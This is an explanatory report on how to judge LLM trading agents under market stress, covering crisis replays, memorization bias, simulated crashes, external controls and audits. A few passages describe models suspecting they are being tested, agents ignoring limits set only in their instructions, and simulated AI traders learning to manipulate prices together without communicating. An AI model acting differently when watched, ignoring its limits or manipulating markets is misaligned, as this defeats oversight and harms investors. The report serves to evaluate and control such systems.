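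The two sides are partly answering different questions. A supervisor can reasonably decide not to impose a penalty in the middle of a crash, whoever is at fault, and freezing the multipliers did that. Deleting the exceptions was a judgement about the models, and the evidence for it is mixed. Supervisors would have done better to keep the exceptions on record, count the cluster as one stress episode, and ask why one bank had eight exceptions and another had none.

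Supervisors have not always been so lenient. After new American tariffs shook markets in April 2025, JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Bankers again blamed the market. An exception shows that a forecast was wrong, not necessarily that the bank traded badly. American banks' trading revenues hit a record in the same quarter as the tariff shock, and in March 2020 the largest banks earned more from new trades than they lost on existing positions.

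### What a trading agent would need

A bank's risk model makes a forecast that somebody can check every day, and the penalty for misses is fixed in advance. A trading agent usually has neither, so its owner sees gains and losses but has no forecast from the day before of how large a loss to expect.

The owner could have the agent state a 99% VaR each evening. Running a separate program that calculates it from the agent's positions would be more reliable. Either method would give 250 checks a year instead of a couple of stress episodes. But an agent that reported an enormous VaR every evening would never have an exception. Capital rules discourage banks from doing this, because a higher VaR means they must hold more capital. An owner would need a similar deterrent, such as a lower position limit when the stated VaR is higher.

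A short record makes the test much weaker. For an agent with 125 trading days (six months), the Committee's method starts the yellow zone at three exceptions. A model that covers only 97% of days would then stay in the green zone 27% of the time, twice as often as with a full year.

Counting exceptions also doesn't identify systems like Foster and Young's mimic, which gain steadily until they lose everything. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 5,000 each day, the correct 99% VaR is zero, because the system loses money on far fewer than 1% of days. It would run for 20 years on average before its first exception, which would be the loss of the whole account. Even then it would be in the green zone, with one exception in 250 days. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors should worry more about losses far above the forecast, but the size of a loss doesn't affect the count.

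The owner of an AI agent could copy a fixed penalty by committing to cut the agent's positions, much as a bank that can't raise more capital has to cut its risk by a quarter when its multiplier is 4 instead of 3. Deciding when to waive the penalty is harder. Banks have a supervisor to decide, but an agent's owner or vendor would be excusing their own system. Under the current Basel standard, trading desks can be exempted only when accurate models at several banks fail together. Failing together would be a poor excuse for agents built on the same few language models, because a flaw in one of those models could make thousands of agents fail on the same day.

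## Can an AI be tested on crises that have already happened?

The owner of a new trading agent can test it on a past crash instead of waiting years for the next one. The agent trades with imaginary money, using recorded prices and news from the autumn of 2008, March 2020 or April 2025. This is a backtest confined to a crisis. It tests the version the owner is about to use, whereas a live record may come mostly from retired versions.

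### How a replay works

A program releases the recorded data one step at a time. For the evening of 9 March 2020, for example, the agent receives prices and headlines up to that point and replies with its orders. The program fills them at the next morning's recorded prices, updates the account and moves on to 10 March. At the end, the evaluator can see the drawdown and any broken limits, much as in a stress record.

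The recorded prices don't react to the agent's own orders. In the Ford example, a replay might sell all 10,000 shares at the recorded price of $9.99 and credit the agent with $99,900, even if the real order book would have paid only $91,350. A careful replay deducts an estimated cost for the order's effect on the price. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) calculates this cost by multiplying a stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. An order for 1% of the volume in a stock that moves 2% a day then costs an extra 0.2%. The estimate rises with volatility, but it can't reproduce an afternoon when most market makers cancel their bids. This limitation matters most if thousands of agents sell together. Researchers have to study that case in simulated markets where orders do move prices.

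The next crisis may also differ in kind from the recorded ones. AI hedge funds would have learned little about January 2021, their worst month, from replays of 2008 and 2020. There are few crises to replay, too. Even if an agent survived 2008, March 2020 and April 2025, and the three counted as independent episodes of one kind, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 63%. A developer who has adjusted the agent until it survives all three can't count them as evidence.

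### How the future leaks into the past

Look-ahead bias arises when a backtest gives the system information published after the time of the trade. News is a common source because many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a company report published at 16:05 is paired with that day's closing price, set at 16:00. Wang used 2026 data to test a rule that buys after a company beats estimates or raises its outlook and sells short after the opposite. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price.

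The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies, but nobody in January 2020 knew which companies would be the largest six years later. Equal investments in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

Language models may also have read about the crisis in training, and limiting the test data to what was available at the time does not remove that knowledge. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling it to ignore later knowledge did not help.

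A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Replaying a crisis from after the cutoff avoids testing the model on events its training text may cover, but newer models have fewer such crises. The six models in Wang's study have stated cutoffs between December 2023 and June 2026. The 2008 and 2020 crashes came before all six cutoffs, and April 2025 came before four. For a model released tomorrow, there may be no past crisis that falls after its cutoff.

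### How to detect it

The simplest check is to ask the model. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.25 for periods after the model's cutoff. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that does badly on such questions may still hold the information, because another question might bring it out.

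An evaluator can also run the same period twice, once openly and once in disguise. For the disguised runs, Wang replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled each price series to start at 100. The open runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents held more stock when they saw real names. But the disguise may fail. Ren and colleagues report that models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues, and a crash can offer larger ones, such as an index losing a third of its value in 23 trading days.

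Leaks in the replay software need a different check. Wang replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then confirms that everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It caught only 36 at first, because the agents traded every fifth day and the check was often run on days in between. When run on trading days, it caught all 48. The deflated Sharpe ratio can't replace this check because it corrects for luck, not for access to future prices.

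### How much does memory inflate the results?

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published designs for trading agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in two half-years, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. The researchers chose these periods because the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% and 13.4%. In the second period, after the model's cutoff, the agents' total returns were 50 to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62% lower. Ren and colleagues repeat the Sharpe ratio figure.

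Memorization is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Two half-years with the same market return can still differ in volatility and in which stocks rose. Xu and colleagues make the general objection that testing on a later period changes the market as well as what the model knows about it, so a drop in performance alone can't establish memorization. Neither half-year had a day when the S&P 500 fell by 4%, so the figure also isn't direct evidence about crises.

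As further evidence for their view, Li and colleagues altered the inputs at 30 important moments for each of ten stocks, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random one. Between 69 and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent that repeats memorized history would behave this way, but so would one that gives little weight to its inputs.

Look-ahead bias looks smaller in the narrower task of forecasting next-day returns from news. According to Ren and colleagues, ChronoBERT's developers trained a separate language model for each year, using only text published by then, and found that the bias in this task was modest. In a later version of this work, the restricted model achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, so at least 54 to 62% of the apparent forecasting ability was genuine. Ren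 and colleagues also describe a study in which hiding the company's name improved returns even in the period covered by the model's training data, because the model's general associations with the company had interfered with its forecasts.

These findings are compatible. A model judging one headline gains from memory only if it recalls what one stock did on one day, whereas an agent that trades for six months can profit from the much vaguer memory that chip makers did well in 2021. An agent also doesn't necessarily use what it remembers. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well, but its forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the real company names.

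When an agent is tested on a past crisis, the likely direction of the bias matters more than its exact size. Training data about the crisis will usually improve the agent's result, so a good result in March 2020 is weak evidence of skill. A bad result is harder to dismiss, because an agent that used this data would have sold in February and bought in late March.

### What agents did in replayed markets

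Wang's agents did nearly the reverse. Wang ran six models from four vendors through 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, in 91 runs. The agents could hold up to ten stocks and traded once every five trading days. In the disguised runs, stocks made up 69% of their accounts when the market peaked on 19 February 2020. By the time prices hit bottom on 23 March, that share had dropped to 14%. It was back up to only 42% when June ended, although the market had already made most of its recovery.

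| Return | 2020 | 2022 | 2026, to 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, lowest to highest average | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| SPY | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

In a side experiment with two of the models, the agents lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, about half as much as the market. But because they had sold, they missed the rebound. A record of the crash alone would make selling look like good judgement.

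Wang then split each run's return into what the agent earned by holding the market and certain styles of stock, such as fast-growing companies, and the remainder, which investors call alpha. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any single run because an alpha below roughly 14% a year would not have stood out from the noise. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' individual trades also did no better than trades in a random stock from the same sector on the same day.

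The agents were much better at following rules. Adding an instruction to keep at least 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30 percentage points and its largest drawdown by 9 points. Together, this rule and three others raised its return by 12.6 points in 2022 but lowered it by 25.5 points in 2020. An owner may learn more from replaying several versions of the instructions than from comparing models, especially if the replays include the recovery.

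Most other benchmarks cover shorter periods. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 large American stocks from 3 March to 30 June 2025, and compared their results with buying equal amounts of all 20 and holding them. The abstract says most agents "struggle to outperform" buy-and-hold, but the results section says most beat it. The reported returns support the results section, since eight of the 13 models earned more than the baseline's 0.4%, and the best earned 2.5%.

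The margin is too small to support a strong conclusion. Each figure is an average of three runs. One leading model, Kimi-K2, had a lead of 1.5 points, but the standard deviation between its runs was 1.7 points. The benchmark also excludes trading costs, although the agents could trade every day.

Those four months contain one stress episode by the earlier criterion of a 4% daily fall in a broad index. The S&P 500 fell by more than that on both 3 and 4 April, but the same tariff announcement caused both falls. Chen and colleagues also compared January to April 2025 with May to August. Every agent trailed buy-and-hold in the first period, which included the crash, and beat it in the second. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in the rising market but last in the falling one, so its results in the calm months were a poor guide to how it performed under stress.

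AI trading systems have done no better in longer tests. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li and Cucuringu (2025) tested strategies over two decades and on more than 100 stocks and funds, and found that the advantages reported in earlier studies deteriorated. The models' training data covered most of those years, which should have helped them.

Two studies are more favourable. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* tests a system that hides company names from four language-model agents and passes their scores to a separately trained trading program. The system averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over 20 runs covering the first seven months of 2025, and it did best in volatile markets. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that an account with imaginary money gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, against 14.4% for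 SPY, but with a larger drawdown. However, that account followed fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' advice. Replays that used the models' advice also beat the index, but they covered only a few months of a rising market.

Live contests such as Agent Market Arena avoid the memory problem by having agents trade in current markets. But each day happens only once, as Wang points out, so later models can't be tested on the same days. The organisers also have to wait for a crisis before they can see how agents trade in one.

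### Bad data and warning signs

A replay can also include faults that didn't occur in the real crisis. TradeTrap, a testing framework for trading agents, corrupts one part of an agent's inputs or records at a time. Tests with it have shown that small errors can lead to concentrated positions and large losses. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which altering one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text cut annual returns by 3.7 points on average and by up to 17.7. Data feeds are more likely to fail when markets are in turmoil, so an owner has good reason to add such faults to a crisis replay.

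In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) looked for signs that an agent is about to lose money. Xue's test system, TradeArena, records each agent's written plan, the positions it wants, and what a separate risk program allows. Xue converted the plans into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then compared the four steps before each of 80 drawdowns with normal steps. In 85 to 98% of cases, depending on the conversion method, the plans became more alike before the drawdown, as if the agent were considering fewer options.

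Most of these signs are in what the agents wrote, since the companies don't give researchers access to their models' internal activity. When Xue told three models to return only positions, with no written reasoning, two of them still showed the narrowing in their positions. A simple classifier separated the weeks before the largest drawdown from normal weeks with an accuracy of about 80% in several runs. If it is equally good at recognising both kinds of week, a year with four pre-drawdown weeks would produce about three correct warnings and nine false ones. Xue does not claim the method is ready to predict failures in real use.

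TradeArena's replays of the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank are more immediately useful. Xue hid the dates and ran four leading models through 12 decisions in each crisis. The risk program intervened in every run, often because a model tried to take large positions in several stocks that tend to fall together, such as bank stocks. The final returns don't show this, because they include only the trades that the risk program let through. An evaluator should keep a record of the orders an agent tried to place as well as those that went through.

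### What a valid replay needs

Current studies fall well short of a sound test. Xu and colleagues examined 18 papers on language-model trading for six common weaknesses. None fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs or the selection of the best configuration. Only four gave even minimal evidence from more than one kind of market. The sample wasn't random. A gap in reporting doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but readers can't tell whether it is.

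*The Alpha Illusion*, a paper from May 2026, argues that reported profits of this kind are no evidence that an agent is ready for real money. The paper's main advice, as summarised by harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, is to use language models to extract information from news and company filings, and to leave forecasts, risk limits and orders to separate programs. Those programs are also much easier to test on past crises, since most of them weren't trained on news coverage of those events.

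For an agent that makes its own decisions, the best data come from after the model's training cutoff. If no crisis has happened since then, the evaluator has to disguise an old one and check how much of it the model recognises. Changing the course of the crisis also helps. In a version of March 2020 in which prices keep falling through the summer, an agent that remembers the rebound and buys early will lose money.

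Tests need to use trading costs that are realistic for a crisis, when the gap between bids and offers widens. Costs can be decisive even in ordinary markets. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year, five-stock test of TradingAgents, one of the five designs in *Profit Mirage*, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

The evaluator should also run each crisis many times. Wang's runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If an agent breaks its loss limit in one of every 20 attempts at the same crash, three runs will miss it 86% of the time. However, a hundred runs through March 2020 still cover only one stress episode.

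Finally, the evaluator should report every run and every version of the instructions. FinMem, another of the five designs, shows why. According to Xu and colleagues, its developers chose the risk setting that earned the most in the test period, so the test could no longer show how well that setting would work on new data.

Even a replay that meets all these conditions may not show how the agent would behave with real money, because recent language models often suspect they are being tested.

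## What do simulated crashes show about many AI agents trading together?

An agent can do well in every replay of a past crisis and still help cause a crash when many similar agents trade at once. In a thinly traded stock priced at $100, one agent that sells 300 shares after bad news might lower the price by 12 cents. If 400 agents run on similar language models and read the same news, they may all sell within a few minutes, and the price could fall by almost 10%, even though each sale is small and permitted.

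A track record can also become outdated as the number of similar agents grows. Selling on bad news may be harmless when 100 similar agents hold the stock but harmful when 300 do, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

### How a simulated market works

In an agent-based simulation, a program creates many separate traders, each with its own money and way of deciding, and the price results from their combined orders. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built one in which the traders can be language models. Each round has four steps:

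1. The program gives every agent the market data and its instructions, such as to act as a value investor or a market maker.
2. Each agent replies with an estimate of the stock's value, its reasons, and any orders.
3. The program shuffles the orders, checks that the agents can afford them, and matches buyers with sellers through an order book.
4. The trades set a new price, which the agents see in the next round.

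In a simulated market, one agent's sale changes the price that the others react to, which doesn't happen in a replay of past market data. Lopez-Lira's simulated agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, so the mix of roles they were given largely determined whether the market formed a bubble or reacted too slowly to news.

Asking a language model for every decision is slow and expensive. Researchers can instead record a model's decisions in a range of situations beforehand, then have the simulated traders choose each action as often as the model did in that situation. They can also replace the order book with a formula that moves the price a set amount for each share sold.

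### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026) used this method in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They first rated 15 academic designs for trading agents with their FARSIGHT framework, which covers both market stress and security. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. In TradingAgents, one round of reasoning took about four minutes. Seven designs have public code, and none of it enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacks the stop-loss that its paper describes. These are research prototypes with no connection to a broker, so a firm that deployed one could add such limits itself.

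To measure how much the missing controls mattered, Wang and Saxena asked three models what to do with 300 shares in 108 situations, three times each. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. After a false headline with bad news about the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in such cases, but often bought more if it had only just bought the shares.

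The simulated market has one stock, worth $100, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, or up to five times as much after a volatile minute. Traders who know the stock's true value buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that value. The agents hold 300 shares each and decide every four minutes, at staggered times.

The value traders determine how much selling the market can absorb. To imitate the flash crash of 2010, an outside seller gets rid of 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The price falls until the value traders buy at the same rate, which happens about $9.17 below the true value (733/80). That is the 9.2% fall in a market without agents. Adding 400 agents gives these results, averaged over 50 runs:

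| | Deepest fall after a false headline | Deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with the exchange's pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with a halt and loss limits outside the model | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 92% of runs with 200. It caused a crash in every run with 300 or more agents, for each model. With 400 agents, the crash left the agents' own investors 5.2% behind where they would have been if the agents had held their shares.

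Together, the 400 agents own about half as many shares as the outside seller sells, but each sells all its shares in one order, and all the orders arrive within four minutes. By the same arithmetic as before, selling at that rate should lower the price by about 6%. The rest of the fall presumably comes from orders that arrive in clumps after volatility has made the market more fragile.

The Luna agents show how misleading a stress record can be. They did not worsen the 2010-sized crash, because they ignore price changes, but they crashed the market in every run after one false headline. An evaluator who had seen them only in crashes like the 2010-sized one would have found a perfect record.

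### Which controls worked

American exchanges have a circuit breaker for single stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, trading pauses if the price spends 15 seconds at least 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. Trading didn't pause in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' sales took about four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

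Two controls outside the language model did much better. One freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The other stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. In runs with the headline, most of the improvement came from the freeze. With only the loss limit, 6% of those runs still crashed, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

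The freeze also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The simulated market is normally so quiet that a fall of roughly 0.2% in a minute triggers the freeze, and two agents selling in quick succession can cause such a fall.

In the simulations, the effect of a loss limit depended heavily on what it did when an agent reached it. Many investors use a stop-loss, which sells the position at a set loss instead of halting the agent. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales then did the same to more agents. A stop-loss could look excellent in one account's record for years, as long as few other accounts in the same stock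 had one.

### How alike are the models?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared seven models in 64 market scenarios. Any competent trader buys when a stock is clearly too cheap, so they removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining parts still went the same way across models, and more strongly for more capable models. A pair's average score on general ability tests accounted for roughly half of the variation in agreement between pairs. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

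The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. The reported significance levels probably overstate the evidence for a link with capability.

Adding more models doesn't remove this shared component. If N traders' leftover decisions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

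Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for an unlimited number of them, so even a thousand such models would together vary about as much as two independent ones.

This similarity can help or hurt, depending on the information the agents receive. In a simulated market where the stock's value jumped twice, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with LLM agents a few at a time. When the agents had a good signal of the value, adding more of them made the price follow the value more closely. When all of them read the same false commentary, the average pricing error in a market of only agents was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. These experiments used three models, with all agents in a market running the same one, and only three to five runs per setting. The evidence that capability increases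 agreement comes from the separate comparison of seven models.

Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments that seem to contradict this. Language models in these experiments herded, or followed the crowd, less often than people did and relied mainly on their own information. That is good evidence against one kind of panic, in which each trader sells because others are selling. But agents that ignore one another will still sell together if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. Ren and colleagues also describe a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had included in their input. If many agents receive the same ratings, they could end up making the same trades.

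### Similar opinions or similar rules

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated automated wealth management, in which an agent manages each client's savings. The agents form opinions about 20 large American stocks and adjust their portfolios. Many also follow automatic risk rules, such as halving all positions after a 15% loss. Kohli took the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, and the models' market shares from current chatbot use, about 80% of which goes to one company. With these figures, the agents' opinions are only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve.

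Yet these similar opinions hardly moved the market as a whole, because an agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to pay for it. The large falls came from the risk rules, which made many agents cut all their holdings at once. Kohli tested this on actual share returns from seven past episodes. Agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, from about 40% to 48% for these stocks. But in the slower declines of 2008 and 2022 they did not make the lowest point any lower, because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

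Three changes together reduced Kohli's measure of severe agent-driven falls by 63%: spreading sales over five days, varying the settings of the risk rules, and capping the agents' trading on days when they all trade heavily. Dividing the clients equally among ten model providers changed the measure by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Having several providers did help when only one provider's model misread the news. The resulting fall was about 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents and 0.19% if it served 10%. Using different models therefore protects against one model's mistake, but not against a rule that all the agents share.

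Kohli's agents are formulas, not language models, and 10% of the American stock market would be several trillion dollars. The 8.6-point figure applies to a possible future in which such agents manage thousands of times more money than they do today.

### Agents that learn to plan

AI traders can also learn to move a market on purpose. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulation in which a few well-informed AI traders learn by trial and error and can plan several steps ahead. They share the market with trend-followers, who buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. When trend-following is strong, the AI traders learn, without communicating, to push the price above the stock's value together and then sell to the trend-followers.

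Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, presents the result of this joint work as a price path instead of a single number. When the stock's value rises, the price overshoots it, then falls back as the planners sell. Each planner would have an excellent trading record, with steady profits and no sign of an agreement. Goldstein therefore argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough, and that regulators may need to stop relying on proof of communication or intent.

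Goldstein also considers such experiments more credible than experiments on people, because AI agents don't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is reasonable for his algorithms, which choose actions from a table of expected profits. It is less convincing for language models, which often treat a situation as a possible test. Even if an agent behaves exactly as it would in a real market, its results may differ from real ones if the simulated market is inaccurate.

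The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is also studying LLM agents in a simulated market, in *Project Logos*. The project will compare the agents with traders that follow fixed rules, look for causes of correlated behaviour, and examine whether the agents amplify stress. The comparison could help show which behaviours are specific to language models rather than common to all automated traders. The project's poster lists these aims and a planned report, but no results.

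### How much depends on the assumptions

FARSIGHT's most striking result, a crash in every run, depends on how many agents there are and how they sell. Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time and counted the headline runs with DeepSeek agents that crashed:

| Assumption | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
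| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| The headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle, from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Timing matters most. Real agents don't all share a four-minute cycle, and when the simulated agents' cycles varied, most runs with 400 agents ended without a crash. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs, so varied timing raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash but doesn't remove the risk.

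Order sizes also need to be scaled to match real accounts. Wang and Saxena estimate that in a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents would be enough, or about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,700 in total. Together, the 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of one stock, almost a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. Matching that would take over 26,000 average accounts, each invested entirely in that stock.

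The other traders are simplified too. FARSIGHT's value traders always know what the stock is worth and never stop buying, whereas many real market makers withdraw or sell in a crash. That would make real crashes worse than simulated ones. But fast professional traders might notice that agents were selling off a sound stock and buy it sooner. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could make the falls smaller or, by selling ahead of the agents, larger.

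None of these simulations has been tested against a real crash involving LLM agents, because agents haven't yet traded enough to provide one. The 9.2% fall in FARSIGHT resembles 2010 because Wang and Saxena chose an outside sale of about the right size. They ran 15 simulations in which Luna made live decisions after the headline, and 14 crashed, the same number as with the recorded probabilities. This is good evidence that the recorded probabilities are a good substitute for Luna's live decisions, but it doesn't test whether the market is realistic. Kohli's market is about as volatile as the real one, but its volatility barely changes when the agents are removed, so the match can't confirm what the agents do in a crash.

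The crash of October 1987 would be a harder test. Investors then managed $60–90 billion using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell. Kohli considers this the closest precedent, but his share data begin in 1990. A model that reproduced the crash from those formulas would be much more convincing.

Researchers have also compared simulated markets with laboratory experiments on people, with mixed results. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM agents reproduced patterns seen in human bubble experiments. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), however, the smallest model tested produced the most human-like and most efficient markets. A simulation that uses large models in place of human traders may therefore misrepresent how people trade, even if it accurately shows how AI agents trade.

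### What they can and can't support

Simulations are best at comparing controls. FARSIGHT runs each control with the same random noise and the same shock as the run without it, so any difference between the two runs comes from the control. With the freeze and loss limit together, the average fall stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents in all 15 market settings. Kohli simulated 20 stocks over years instead of one stock over an hour, but also found that restraining automatic selling works better than diversifying the models. An owner has good reason to prefer a limit that halts an agent to one that sells everything at once.

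Simulated crashes can't be used to predict how often real ones will happen. The researchers start every shock themselves, so a 100% crash rate means only that a crash followed every time a false headline reached nearly all the agents. To estimate a yearly frequency, we would also need to know how often such headlines appear and how many agents hold the same stock. The number of agents matters a great deal, since the crash rate rises from 2% with 100 agents to 100% with 300.

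Brokerages could start measuring herding among agents. A standard measure compares the share of traders who are buying a particular stock with the share who are buying across all stocks. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies this measure to live trading by agents. Each entry in a stress record could also give the number of other accounts that used the same model to trade the same stock, which a brokerage can calculate but a single owner can't.

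## What can an audit establish that the record cannot?

In an audit, someone who did not build or run the trading system examines its records, controls and tests. The auditor can check whether the system's stress record is accurate. The owner or vendor usually compiles that record and wants it to look good, and even an honest one may lose data or misread a log. The auditor can also test safeguards that no crisis has yet triggered.

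### An audit, step by step

Suppose a vendor reports that its trading agent went through six stress episodes without a failure. Stress means a fall of at least 4% in a broad share index, and failure means a drawdown above 10%. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 39%.

The auditor first checks that no episode is missing. Exchange data show every day since the agent's launch on which the index fell that far, and the broker's records show whether the agent was running. In this case the auditor finds eight episodes. The vendor left out one because the agent switched itself off within a minute, and another because the customer later closed the account. Neither was a failure, but the auditor could not have found them from the vendor's files alone.

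The auditor then identifies which version of the system was running in each episode. For an LLM agent, the auditor compares the vendor's version history with dated outside evidence, such as the AI company's log of which model answered each request. In the example, the vendor switched to a new model after the fifth episode, so only three episodes involved the version now on sale.

Next, the auditor recomputes every outcome from the broker's list of completed trades and the exchange's prices. The vendor had valued the account only at each day's close. Valued minute by minute, the account fell 13% in one of the last three episodes before recovering, which counts as a failure. Nobody falsified a number, but the clean record of six episodes has become one failure in three, and the upper bound on the failure rate has risen from 39% to 86%.

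The limits and the kill switch need their own tests. The auditor can connect a copy of the system to a simulated exchange, feed it falling prices until the account passes its limit, and see whether the orders stop. They should press the kill switch while orders are open, because a switch that blocks new orders may leave old ones in the order book. Both tests are worth repeating with a price feed missing. These tests can reveal a limit that somebody switched off, set too high, or wrote only into the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow.

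Finally, the auditor samples individual decisions. For each one, the auditor determines what inputs the agent received, what order it placed and whether it had permission, then replays the decision to see whether the same inputs produce the same order.

Here the auditor has far more data than someone who counts crashes. Suppose the agent made 5,000 decisions in its three episodes. If the auditor draws 59 at random and finds nothing wrong, the formula used earlier for clean episodes gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 5,000 are faulty. This holds even if decisions made in the same crash resemble one another, because the claim covers only those 5,000 decisions, not the next crash. But if only three of the 5,000 broke a limit, the sample would have just a 3.5% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore also examine the largest orders, those that a control blocked,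 and every case in which a person overrode a warning.

### What the rules require

In the EU and Britain, the main rules are technical standards called RTS 6, which have applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must test its algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and have a kill switch. Once a year it must assess its own compliance, and its risk managers must write a validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report.

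The annual assessment includes a stress test in which the firm's systems must handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. The test shows whether the software keeps running under heavy load, but not whether it trades sensibly in a crash. The tests done before the software is first used are supposed to cover how it behaves in stressed markets.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule requires controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a market maker that nearly collapsed after a software error in 2012.

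American banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 version in April. It recommends that objective experts challenge each important model and that banks compare its output with what happened. But it isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to request information about banks' use of such systems "in the near future".

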